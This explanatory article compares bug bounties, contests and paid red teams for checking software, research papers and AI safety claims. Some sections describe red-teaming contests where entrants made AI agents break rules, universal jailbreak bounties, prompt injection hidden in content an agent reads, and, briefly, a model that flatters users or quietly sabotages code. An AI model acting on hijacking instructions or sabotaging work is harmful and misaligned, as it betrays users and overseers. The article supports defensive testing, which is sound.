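# Paying people to find flaws: bounties, prizes and red-team contracts as a way to check software, science and AI safety claims

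## What it means to pay people to find flaws

Some companies, universities and governments pay outsiders to look for mistakes in software, published research or claims about how safe an AI system is. The practice developed in computer security, where most people know it as the bug bounty. In August 2026, for example, researchers at the security firm XBOW combined three previously unknown errors in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that ran their code on a Windows computer as soon as its user opened a web page. After they reported it, Google confirmed and fixed the errors and paid XBOW $250,000, the most it offers for a single Chrome report, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

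The winning attempt took six days. XBOW's staff chose the targets and directed AI agents, which searched Chrome's source code and drafted the attack. The company put the AI charges at about $40,000. Going by that figure alone, the attempt was financially worthwhile if XBOW had more than a 16% chance of earning the reward. But the figure leaves out salaries and months of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete attack on Chrome took two months. One version of the winning attack nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the errors in it, but the team had a spare ready and swapped it in.

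### Who pays, who looks and who decides

In a scheme like Google's, a flaw is a defect in a product, paper or claim that qualifies for payment under the scheme's rules. Plenty of real defects don't qualify. The sponsor is whoever pays for the checking, in this case Google. The checker is anyone who looks for flaws for pay or in the hope of it. Checkers do much the same job in each field, but security firms call them bug hunters or researchers, scientists call them reviewers and AI companies call them red-teamers.

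A person or body, called the arbiter, also has to decide whether a report is valid and how serious the flaw is. At Google, the arbiter works for the sponsor. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from the inside. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type of flaw and severity. Its engineers then assess each report and set the final sum, adjusting it for such things as the quality of the write-up. Most reports do not reveal a bug. Because Google's engineers make the decision, the checker has to trust a company that saves money each time it rejects a report.

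Google's offer is an open bounty, a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw and nothing for an unsuccessful search. As Wang and colleagues point out, these checkers have no contract for their time, and their earnings depend on skill, luck and whether there was a bug to find. A contest runs for a limited time and awards a fixed prize pool to the best or first finders. Losers also earn nothing, but they know beforehand how much money is on offer and when the search will end.

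The sponsor can also carry the risk that the search finds nothing. A red team is a group that attacks a system or criticises a study to expose its flaws, and a red-team contract pays the group for its time whether or not it finds any. Companies that hire "ethical hackers" to probe their networks often pay them this way.

Actual schemes often mix the forms. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, which iTnews described in *Microsoft raises Zero Day Quest bug bounties to US$5 million*, resembled a contest in 2025 because it had a two-month window and successful entrants could earn a place at an invitation-only hacking event. But Microsoft paid for each flaw, as in an open bounty, and added 50% for critical ones.

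### Why people check too little

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt that influenced European financial policy in favor of austerity. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation in their spreadsheet left out 5 of the 20 countries they had meant to include. The psychologist Malte Elson, who recounts the episode in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), says that this and two other errors made the study's conclusions weaker than they had first appeared. Reinhart and Rogoff supplied their data and admitted the errors, but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

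Elson is bothered by how the error was found. Many people had a stake in that spreadsheet, but no one opened it to check until a student did so for homework.

Suppose that 10,000 people rely on a study and that a hidden flaw in it would cost each of them $50. A careful check costs $5,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding such a flaw in time. The check is worth 0.1 × 10,000 × $50, or $50,000, to the readers as a group, which is ten times what it costs, but only 0.1 × $50, or $5, to any single reader. Each reader therefore does better to wait for someone else to do it. More generally, if n people rely on a result, a flaw would cost each of them b, and a check costs c and succeeds with probability p, then the check is worth doing whenever p × n × b is greater than c. A reader acting alone has reason to do it only when p × b is greater than c. The gap between these conditions grows with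 n, so the shortfall in checking can be largest for the work that the most people rely on.

In economics, a public good benefits people who did not pay for it, so private buyers tend to buy too little of it. Street lighting is a standard example. A published correction is also a public good because it helps every later reader, including those who contributed nothing to finding the error.

In science, looking for errors can leave the checker worse off. Universities hire and promote people mainly for new findings, and Nature describes the search for errors in published papers as "neither systematic nor rewarded". The people with the technical skill to do it are often doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They may put themselves in a difficult position by questioning the work of a senior researcher who might one day sit on a hiring committee.

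A software company has less of this problem because it owns the product. If criminals exploit a hole in Chrome, Google bears some of the damage in repairs and lost trust, so it has a selfish reason to buy reports even though most of the benefit goes to Chrome's users. A published paper has no such owner. Its readers are scattered, and its authors usually stand to lose from a correction.

Free software falls somewhere in between. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which gives its browser away, offered $500 for each critical security bug. Two outside donors, the software company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, provided the launch money, the foundation said in *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004). Elson would like research funders to play the donors' role in science.

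### From Knuth's cheques to AI safety

One of the oldest open bounties belongs to Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. He paid readers $2.56 for each error they found in his books. The sum is a joke. He explains in his *Frequently Asked Questions* that 256 pennies make one "hexadecimal dollar", because 256 is written as 100 in base 16, which programmers use. By 2008 the system had run for almost forty years. Then thieves began using the account numbers printed on his cheques, and after closing three accounts he switched to certificates from an imaginary bank.

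Knuth (2008) reported in *Recent News* that readers had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. Most of them evidently valued the cheque more as a trophy. Recognition was clearly part of their motivation, but $2.56 is too small a sum to show much about whether checkers care about money.

Knuth also ran into a limit of the method. He had put drafts of his next volume online, with the usual reward for errors, and had heard nothing about several of the exercises he had worked hardest on. They might have been perfect, but he thought it far more likely that readers had avoided the hard material. He could not be sure, because the reward gave nobody a reason to report that they had checked an exercise and found no errors. So he asked readers to tell him when they had read a particular exercise very carefully and believed it to be completely correct.

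Companies adopted the idea later. In October 1995 Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered $1,000 to anyone who found a "severe" security flaw in the test version of its new software, and company merchandise for smaller bugs. Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* noted that Netscape would remain the "final arbiter" of what counted as severe. The offer already had much of the modern arrangement, including rewards that rise with severity and a sponsor that judges the flaws in its own product.

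Google started its programme in 2010. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, then made a business of running bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes such platforms as trusted third parties that handle transactions between organisations and checkers and help organisations design their programmes. The platforms made bounties respectable enough for the Pentagon, which announced its first in March 2016. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens), which draws on interviews with hackers, found that a handful of intermediaries now structure most bounty work, while hackers live with the insecurity of gig workers.

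Bug bounties have grown a good deal since Netscape's day. Microsoft paid more than $20 million between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The money went to 562 people for 2,531 eligible reports, or roughly $8,000 a report.

Scientists followed in about 2020, on a far smaller scale, when a few psychologists began paying colleagues to find flaws in their papers. Since 2024, the ERROR project, which Elson helped found at the University of Bern, has paid reviewers to check highly cited psychology papers.

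Bounties reached AI by way of social media. SIWPS, an institute for the study of war and peace at Columbia University, noted pilot projects in which Facebook and Twitter extended bounties beyond security flaws to harms that their systems do to people. From about 2023 the large AI developers set up programmes as well. Some pay for ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional find, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Others pay for evidence against a claim about how a model behaves, which is harder to price.

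### What counts as proof in each field

Before a sponsor can pay for a flaw, the checker and the arbiter need some way to agree that it exists. Software makes this fairly easy. In April 2025 a researcher known as Micky reported a way to break out of Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. As proof he supplied a program that used the flaw to open the computer's calculator. It worked in 70 to 80% of attempts, and anyone at Google could run it. According to Kovacs in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, Google pays the full amount only for a high-quality report that includes such a demonstration, so most of the burden of proof falls on the checker. The arbiter still has to judge how much harm the flaw could do, but could not easily deny that the exploit works.

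Errors in research papers vary more. Some are close to the software case, such as code that doesn't do what the text describes or a wrong citation, and a patient outsider can confirm them. Others depend on whether a statistical analysis supports the paper's conclusion, and competent people can disagree about that. Ian Hussey, another of ERROR's leaders, told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because the reviewer has to know how likely different kinds of error are. The Reinhart and Rogoff case raises both kinds of question. Anyone can count 15 countries where there should be 20, and Reinhart and Rogoff admitted that mistake, but they did not accept that it undermines the paper, which is a matter of judgement. A scheme that pays more for serious errors has to settle this kind of dispute.

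When a claim is about the safety of an AI system, it can be unclear even whether a finding counts as a flaw. Suppose a company states that its model will not give meaningful help with building a biological weapon, and a checker obtains an answer that looks like help. The arbiter must decide whether the answer is accurate and whether it goes beyond what a library would provide. Specialists may disagree on both, and few of them can test the instructions. The model may also answer differently the next time someone asks. A sponsor can avoid some of these problems by setting a fixed list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, but the two sides may still disagree about whether failing that test makes the company's claim false.

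## Choosing between an open bounty, a contest and a hired team

A sponsor with $10,000 to spend on checking could offer it as a reward for one serious flaw, divide it among the winners of a contest, or hire someone for 200 hours at $50 an hour. If there is no flaw to find, only the bounty costs the sponsor nothing. But a sponsor who hires someone knows who searched and for how long. A contest may bring in thousands of hours of searching for the same $10,000, though many entrants will repeat each other's work.

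### When a bounty is worth a checker's time

Checkers have other uses for their time, so a bounty will attract them only if

(chance of finding a flaw first) × reward + reputation gained ≥ cost of searching.

The cost is mostly the checker's time, valued at what the checker would earn elsewhere. Most programmes pay little or nothing for a second report of a flaw, so the checker has to find it first. XBOW's 16% break-even point for its attack on Chrome comes from the same calculation but leaves out reputation, although the publicity was probably also worth a good deal to a security firm.

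Suppose a search takes a 40-hour week and the checker could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, so it costs her $2,000. The reward is $10,000, and the reputation she can expect to gain is worth $200 to her. If the product is new, there might be an 80% chance that it contains a payable flaw, a 50% chance that she would find the flaw in a week and a 75% chance that nobody would report it before her. Multiplying these gives her a 30% chance of the reward, so the search is worth $3,000 + $200 = $3,200, which is $1,200 more than it costs.

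Now suppose that other people have been searching the product for years. The chance that a payable flaw remains has fallen to 20%. Any remaining flaw has escaped many searches, so she has only a 25% chance of finding it in a week. If she finds it, she has a 60% chance of reporting it first, because she has more rivals. Her chance of the reward is therefore 3%. The search is worth $300 + $200 = $500, and she would do better to look elsewhere.

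To win her back with money alone, the sponsor would have to offer ($2,000 − $200) / 0.03, or $60,000, assuming she doesn't mind risk. If she spent ten weeks on ten such targets, she would have a 74% chance of earning nothing, and someone who needs the income might reasonably refuse. The sponsor would expect to pay 0.03 × $60,000, or $1,800, for each week she searched, close to the $2,000 it would cost to hire her. For a well-checked target, then, a bounty large enough to attract deliberate searches saves the sponsor very little on average and mainly moves the risk onto the checker, who is usually less able to bear it.

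Almost any reward is enough for someone who has already found a flaw in the course of other work. Thomas Herndon, for example, opened Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet for a class assignment, so a bounty would have paid him for a search he had already made. That is a good reason to leave a bounty open even if nobody is likely to go looking for flaws to claim it.

A bigger crowd doesn't bring a proportionate increase in effort, at least in theory. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, modelled a race between expert checkers and criminals in which only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. Each checker in the model settles on an effort of

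K × (p + r) / (N × c),

where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains, p is the reward, r is the value of the reputation that goes to the first finder, N is the number of people searching, criminals included, and c reflects how costly it is to search harder. Because N is on the bottom line, each person does less as the crowd grows. If we apply the formula to a research paper, which no criminal is racing to exploit, 20 checkers would each do half as much as 10 and the total would stay the same. With criminals in the race, extra checkers do raise the total effort on the honest side, but by less and less. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a company running an invitation-only programme should invite fewer experts than the number of criminals it expects.

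The basic model treats all expert checkers as equally skilled. In practice, a twentieth checker may have an idea that the other nineteen did not, which is the best argument for letting anyone take part.

### A bounty on one psychologist's papers

Before offering to pay for corrections to his work, the psychologist Ruben Arslan asked for them through an anonymous form on his website. He reports in *Bug Bounty Program* that the form brought in only one submission, though it was a good one and led to a published erratum. He had received more corrections when his research upset people, but he didn't want to make a habit of upsetting them. So he set aside €2,500, half of a fellowship grant for open-science projects, to pay anyone who found errors in his work.

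Arslan paid more for errors with greater consequences. He paid €10 for a coding error that changed a number in a paper's supplement, €50 for one that changed a number in the main text but no conclusion, €200 for one that changed a conclusion, and €400 for one that changed the main conclusion in the abstract. Typos and missing citations earned a beer. He knew that a missing citation can be a serious fault, but people can argue about one for a long time, so he kept the reward low to discourage both sides from haggling. He paid more for errors in unpublished drafts than for errors in published papers because he could still fix the drafts easily. Nobody could claim for more than five items, and anyone who reported an error that someone else had already found also got a beer.

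Arslan does not report how many claims were paid under these terms, so the only recorded response is the single submission to the unpaid form. The participation condition suggests why rewards of this size might not have drawn many more. Suppose a reader needs ten hours to obtain the data, get the code running and work through it, and values that time at €30 an hour. The search then costs €300. A €50 reward would not cover that even if the reader were certain to find an error. A €400 reward would cover it only if the chance of finding an error that earned it were at least 75%, and few papers are flawed enough for that.

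The offer makes more sense for people who are reanalysing Arslan's data anyway, but there aren't many of them. In a post for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, he compared his papers with formr, the survey software he writes. He makes mistakes in every sizeable new version of formr and usually hears about them early, because users run into them. He suspected that his scientific code had at least as many mistakes, but psychologists rarely reanalyse each other's data, even when they are building on it.

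### A month of attacks on AI agents

A contest can attract a lot of searching for the money spent. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions as well as answer questions. Entrants tried to make 22 anonymised models break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly, and entrants defeated the safeguards in all 44 situations. Gray Swan (2025) put the success rate at about 1.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 6.5% against the least.

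The prize pool was $171,800, or about ten cents an attempt and less than $3 a success. It was that cheap because most entrants worked for nothing. Gray Swan paid cash to only 161 people, and the top ten took almost a third of the money. The most anyone won was $9,262. Averaged over all 2,000 entrants, the pool comes to $86 each, or a little over $4 an hour if they put in 20 hours on average. Some presumably enjoyed it, and the top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute.

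The prize rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* fixed the total payout however badly the models did. Half of the money, $86,000, went to the entrants with the most successes. Another $45,000 went into pools that entrants shared in proportion to their successes, so the payment per success fell as the number of successes rose. In the organisers' example, 3,000 successes would divide a $15,000 pool into payments of $5 each. The contest also offered small bounties of $300 for the first person to make a given model fail in every situation released that week. Another $5,000 was set aside for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed.

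Much of the work was duplicated. An entrant could score only once for a given model in a given situation, but any number of entrants could score for the same pair. With 22 models and 44 situations, there were 968 pairs, so the 62,000 successes averaged about 64 per pair. The top five entrants each scored on 924 pairs, so any one of them alone could have covered nearly all of them. Duplication was unavoidable because the rules required entrants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended.

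How much of this was waste depends on what the sponsors wanted. A single success refutes a claim that a model never breaks a certain rule, so the other 63 add nothing. But estimating how often attacks succeed takes many attempts, and the AI developers who helped pay for the contest also wanted a large stock of attacks for testing later models.

A follow-up contest suggests that the number of entrants matters less than who they are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again finding a way past every model. A small number of skilled entrants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout, so the entrants showed no sign of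 running out of successful attacks when the contest closed.

A contest's closing date is awkward when developers keep releasing new models, so Gray Swan has run its contest repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

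By then good entrants were harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever entrants could usually get past even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Developers have since made their models more resistant, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The participation condition is therefore harder to meet, because searching takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. Contests on well-defended models have the same problem as bounties on well-checked software, and solving it with a bigger prize pool is expensive.

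### Five paid critics and one manuscript

In 2020, before submitting a finished study to a journal, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three colleagues gave the manuscript, data, materials and code to a hired red team. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) describe the trial in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. A call on social media and a blog drew 22 volunteers. The organisers filled five places at random, one each for emotion research, study design, statistics, computational reproducibility and a "wildcard" with other skills. Each member received $200 and had three weeks to report errors.

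The contract included a bonus. *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020) quotes the original terms, which promised $100 to charity for every new "critical problem", up to $2,000. Arslan, who had recently run his own bounty, served as arbiter. He received 107 reports and, after reading the authors' responses, decided that they contained 18 separate critical issues, which he then priced by importance. Five were major errors that might invalidate the paper's inferences, at $100 each, and the rest were minor ones at $10 or $20, so the charity received $660.

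Two of the major errors were limitations the authors had not known about in a key experimental manipulation. The others were a poorly designed and described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement and missing information about the sample. Coles and his colleagues put off submitting the paper and began a new study to deal with some of the problems.

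The five stipends and the donation came to $1,660, or $332 for each major error. That is very little by the standards of research budgets, but it leaves out the time the arbiter and the authors spent on all 107 reports. If each report took them a combined 45 minutes, the total would be about 80 hours, which at $40 an hour would add $3,200 and raise the cost of a major error to roughly $970. Both figures come from a single manuscript, which its authors had volunteered, and nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary journal reviewers for comparison. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a scheme is feasible.

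They had paid for the team's time partly because they worried that it might find little wrong with the paper. The bonuses, which were donations to charity, mattered less than they had expected. In interviews, team members said that the donations were not a strong motive and that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. None of them felt they deserved to be named as authors, and several didn't think authorship would help their careers. Trial and Error, an organisation involved in the trial, also recalled that the critics liked being paid for something they would normally do for free. The sample was only five people, all of whom had volunteered for the job, and a donation to charity is a weaker test of how money affects critics than a bonus they could keep.

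The wildcard place went to Tiago Lubiana, a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper for a journal. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, Lubiana (2020) says that the pay looked fairly good and the application was simple. He worried about making a blunder, but having a job with clear tasks calmed him. He knew no psychology, so he concentrated on the code, which was better than most of what he saw in biology. He probably would not have tried for a bounty on this paper, since he had little reason to expect that he would find anything. The stipend paid for a careful reading of code that probably worked, which was necessary to confirm that it did.

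His account also shows a weakness of paying by the job. "I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something," he wrote, and much of what he sent in suggested small improvements to code that was already tidy. Arslan judged one of his 11 reports to be major. According to Lubiana, the team's median was also 11, so the three members who filed the fewest reports filed at most 33 of the 107 between them, and the other two filed at least 74. A hired team can be as uneven as a crowd, and a sponsor who hires only five people and happens to miss the two most productive will get far less for the money.

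### Matching the form to the claim

An open bounty works best when strangers can examine the product, prove a flaw easily and have a fair chance of finding one. A web browser meets all three conditions because millions of people use it, a working demonstration is usually enough to prove a flaw, and each new version adds code that nobody has searched. Someone starting from nothing usually doesn't have a fair chance of finding a flaw in a published paper.

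A contest suits sponsors who want to compare several systems or need many attempts by a set date. They also need a quick way to score the entries. Gray Swan handled the volume because automated judges gave instant verdicts and human experts heard only appeals. Nobody has an automated judge that can reliably assess whether a psychology experiment supports its conclusion. If 2,000 entrants had filed reports at the same rate as those in the Red Team Challenge, Arslan would have had almost 43,000 to read.

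A red-team contract is usually the better choice when people have already checked a claim heavily, when few would choose to check it, or when the work requires confidential access. Kahn notes that Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. A company that says its model gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon could hardly let the public test a version without safeguards. A contract also gives the sponsor a record of who checked what, which will matter if the checkers find nothing. But the checkers depend on the sponsor for their fee, so the terms have to protect their independence.

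Some of the best arrangements combine guaranteed pay with a reward for results. The checker facing a well-checked product needed $2,000 to make her week worthwhile and could expect only $500. A stipend of $1,500 would close the gap, and the $10,000 reward would still give her a reason to look for serious flaws. The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) did something similar with a contest. Amazon funded all ten university teams it chose, so none had to gamble on winning to take part. Five teams built automated attackers, which competed against AI coding assistants built by the other five.

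The order in which a sponsor uses these schemes also matters. While a product still has many easy flaws, paying by the hour is cheap. A tester on $50 an hour who finds one every four hours costs $200 a flaw, whereas a $1,000 bounty would cost five times as much. Once the hired team has cleared the easy flaws, the sponsor can keep a bounty open for any that people find later. Large companies can afford to run several schemes at once. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers and raised its standing rewards at the same time (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). A contest can also help a sponsor find testers to hire, and Gray Swan now invites its best entrants to join paid testing projects.

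A research funder with a few thousand dollars has to be choosier. It would probably do best to hire two or three reviewers to check the data and code of a paper that many people rely on, and to keep a few hundred dollars for anyone who later reanalyses the data and finds something the reviewers missed.

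## Defining the claim and the flaw that earns payment

Under any form of payment, checkers need to know what will earn it. Claims such as "this model is safe" and "this study is sound" are too vague, because the sponsor can answer almost any finding by saying that it meant something else. The sponsor has to make a claim that one piece of evidence could disprove.

OpenAI has done this for one danger, biological weapons. In April 2026 its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. To qualify, a single prompt had to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions, in a fresh conversation and without setting off OpenAI's moderation system. The offer tests the claim that no such prompt exists. A checker can refute that claim by producing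 one, without anyone having to agree on what "safe" means.

The details settle disputes in advance. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, was in scope, so a prompt that worked only in ChatGPT would not have counted. Because the questions were fixed, the arbiter did not have to decide case by case which subjects are dangerous. Someone still had to decide whether each answer was good enough, and the public terms include neither the questions nor a scoring rule.

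The number of questions also affects how easy the claim is to refute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used ten, on chemical as well as biological dangers. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others, it has a 33% chance of clearing five questions and an 11% chance of clearing ten. So if the questions are about equally hard, OpenAI made its claim easier to refute when it cut the list to five, though it also stopped testing for chemical weapons. The 2025 round offered $10,000 to the first team that cleared the list with several prompts. The 2026 terms set no fixed sum for that and leave payment for all partial successes to OpenAI's discretion.

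A sponsor can treat a research paper in the same way. One failed run can refute the claim that the paper's code and data reproduce every number in it. But readers mostly care whether the experiment supports the conclusion, and a worthless study can still reproduce its numbers.

### Severity tiers for software and for papers

Most sponsors sort payable flaws into severity tiers, ranked by the harm the flaws could do, and set a reward for each tier. The table below compares part of Google's scale for its AI products, announced in October 2025, with the scale Ruben Arslan used for his own papers. The Google figures are maximums and come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's "flagship" products include Search and the Gemini apps, and its "standard" products include AI Studio, a tool for developers.

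| Flaw in a Google AI product | Reward | Flaw in one of Arslan's papers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product | $20,000 | Error changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |
| Same attack in a standard product | $15,000 | Error changes another conclusion | €200 |
| Attack extracts sensitive data from a flagship or standard product | $15,000 | Error changes a number in the main text but no conclusion | €50 |
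| Attack extracts sensitive data from a less important product | $10,000 | Coding error changes a number in the supplement | €10 |

Both scales base payment on a flaw's consequences, regardless of how clever the checker was. Google also considers the product's importance, while Arslan would have paid the same for an error in a paper nobody reads as in one that shaped a field.

The scales differ most in what the arbiter has to decide. An engineer can see whether an attack changed the victim's account, so even the top reward depends on something observable. In a paper, the observable errors are the ones that earn the least. The largest payment depends on whether the main conclusion still holds, which is a matter of judgement, as it was with Reinhart and Rogoff. Arslan could accept that because he was spending a small sum on his own work. A funder paying for errors in other people's papers would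 need an arbiter whom both sides accept.

Sponsors also have to say what counts as one flaw. Arslan limited each person to five claims. Without that limit, a checker who found a single wrong line of code that changed 40 numbers in the main text could have claimed 40 × €50, or €2,000, most of his budget. Under the May 2026 policy for its software bounty, Anthropic pays once for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if the report includes a working demonstration and enough detail for its staff to repeat the attack.

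Pogorelec reports that, according to OpenAI, meeting that standard of proof with a reliable demonstration also helps its engineers write a fix, because the demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could use it and makes the damage visible. Since November 2026 the company has multiplied the basic reward for high-quality reports.

### Current terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biosafety bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Checkers apply with a short account of their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. GPT-5.5 left the programme on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes, so an outsider can't be sure which model the claim covers at any given time.

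OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers other kinds of misuse. At its launch in March, these included agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account suspensions (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it.

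Anthropic also runs separate programmes for software flaws and universal jailbreaks. The software bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. For a universal jailbreak, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and raised that to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the maximum is now $35,000 and the checker must get answers to a set list of harmful biological questions. In an earlier trial, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

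Google excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues" from its AI programme altogether, but it seems to pay for prompt injections only when they cause damage. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in something an AI system will read, such as a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek lists them among the exclusions. However, the scale in the table above includes payments for attacks that change a victim's data, and the Forum post gives prompt injection as an example of how such an attack might happen.

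| Programme | What earns payment | Top reward | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety test | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Misuse of a product that causes material harm | $7,500 | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | A new universal jailbreak that gets answers to set biological questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
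| Google AI bounty | Attacks on users' accounts, data or AI services | $20,000 | No jailbreaks or alignment issues |

These offers are fairly new. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had nothing comparable, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. OpenAI introduced a universal jailbreak bounty that same month with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

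### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

According to SecurityWeek, Google says a bounty isn't "the right format" for problems with what a model says. It prefers users to report them through the product, which can pass on the model and the context. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* suggest a deeper reason. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas a risk of abuse often comes with a feature Google wants to keep, so the company can only make it harder to exploit at scale. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly rewards "bug fixes" and not suggestions for general improvement, according to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

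The commercial argument is sound. When Google pays for a report of a security flaw in Chrome, it can fix that flaw. After a company blocks one jailbreak, a slightly different wording may work just as well, so the company could keep paying for variations without making the model much safer. If every variation has the same underlying cause, only the first would earn payment under Anthropic's rule for software anyway.

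The argument assumes that the sponsor is buying repairs. Someone deciding whether to trust a safety claim wants evidence, and a flaw that the company can't fix is more worrying than one it can. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that a severe finding, such as a repeatable way to get real help with a weapon, might lead a company to withdraw a model for a time. The paper argues that developers should pay for almost any flaw that could do substantial harm and isn't simply the user's fault. That would be very hard to judge, since the arbiter would have to estimate the harm for each report. The paper's minimum list is more practical, and includes substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and agents that leak a user's private information.

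OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them. A checker who relies on this clause may spend weeks searching without knowing whether any result would qualify. The Forum post calls for companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, which would take little effort and reduce that risk.

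Narrow rules make entries easier to judge. A fixed list of five questions needs five decisions per entry, and the company can prepare a reference answer for each. But a model could pass OpenAI's biosafety test and still flatter a user into a ruinous investment or quietly sabotage someone's code. Demonstrating either flaw would refute the claim that the model is safe, but it would not earn the payment OpenAI offered for beating the biosafety test.

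### When half the time is too often

In OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a flaw that lets an attacker's text take over someone else's AI agent must recur at least half the time. ITPro's report reads as though this threshold applied to every entry, but OpenAI's page sets it only for that category. Other flaws must be "consistently reproducible", a looser standard. The detailed rules, as the Forum post quotes them, also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious and the checker can show that it was not a fluke.

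For an ordinary software defect, a 50% threshold is generous. Micky's Chrome attack would have passed it easily, and engineers can usually study a bug that appears every other time. The threshold suits misuse much less well. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attacker tries n times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 95% chance in 150. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one success. Taking over agents can be worse, because the attacker can target many at once. If 100,000 agents read a web page containing hidden instructions that work 2% of the time, about 2,000 will follow them. The 50% threshold therefore applies to a kind of attack that can do serious harm even at a low success rate. The Forum post calls the threshold far too high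 and suggests that a single case might be enough.

The same formula shows why a sponsor might resist. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, an arbiter needs 5 attempts if the attack works half the time but 149 if it works 2% of the time. After repairing the 2% flaw, the engineers would need another 149 attempts, all unsuccessful, to be equally confident that they would have seen the flaw if it remained. If each attempt takes an agent ten minutes, 149 attempts take about 25 hours of running time.

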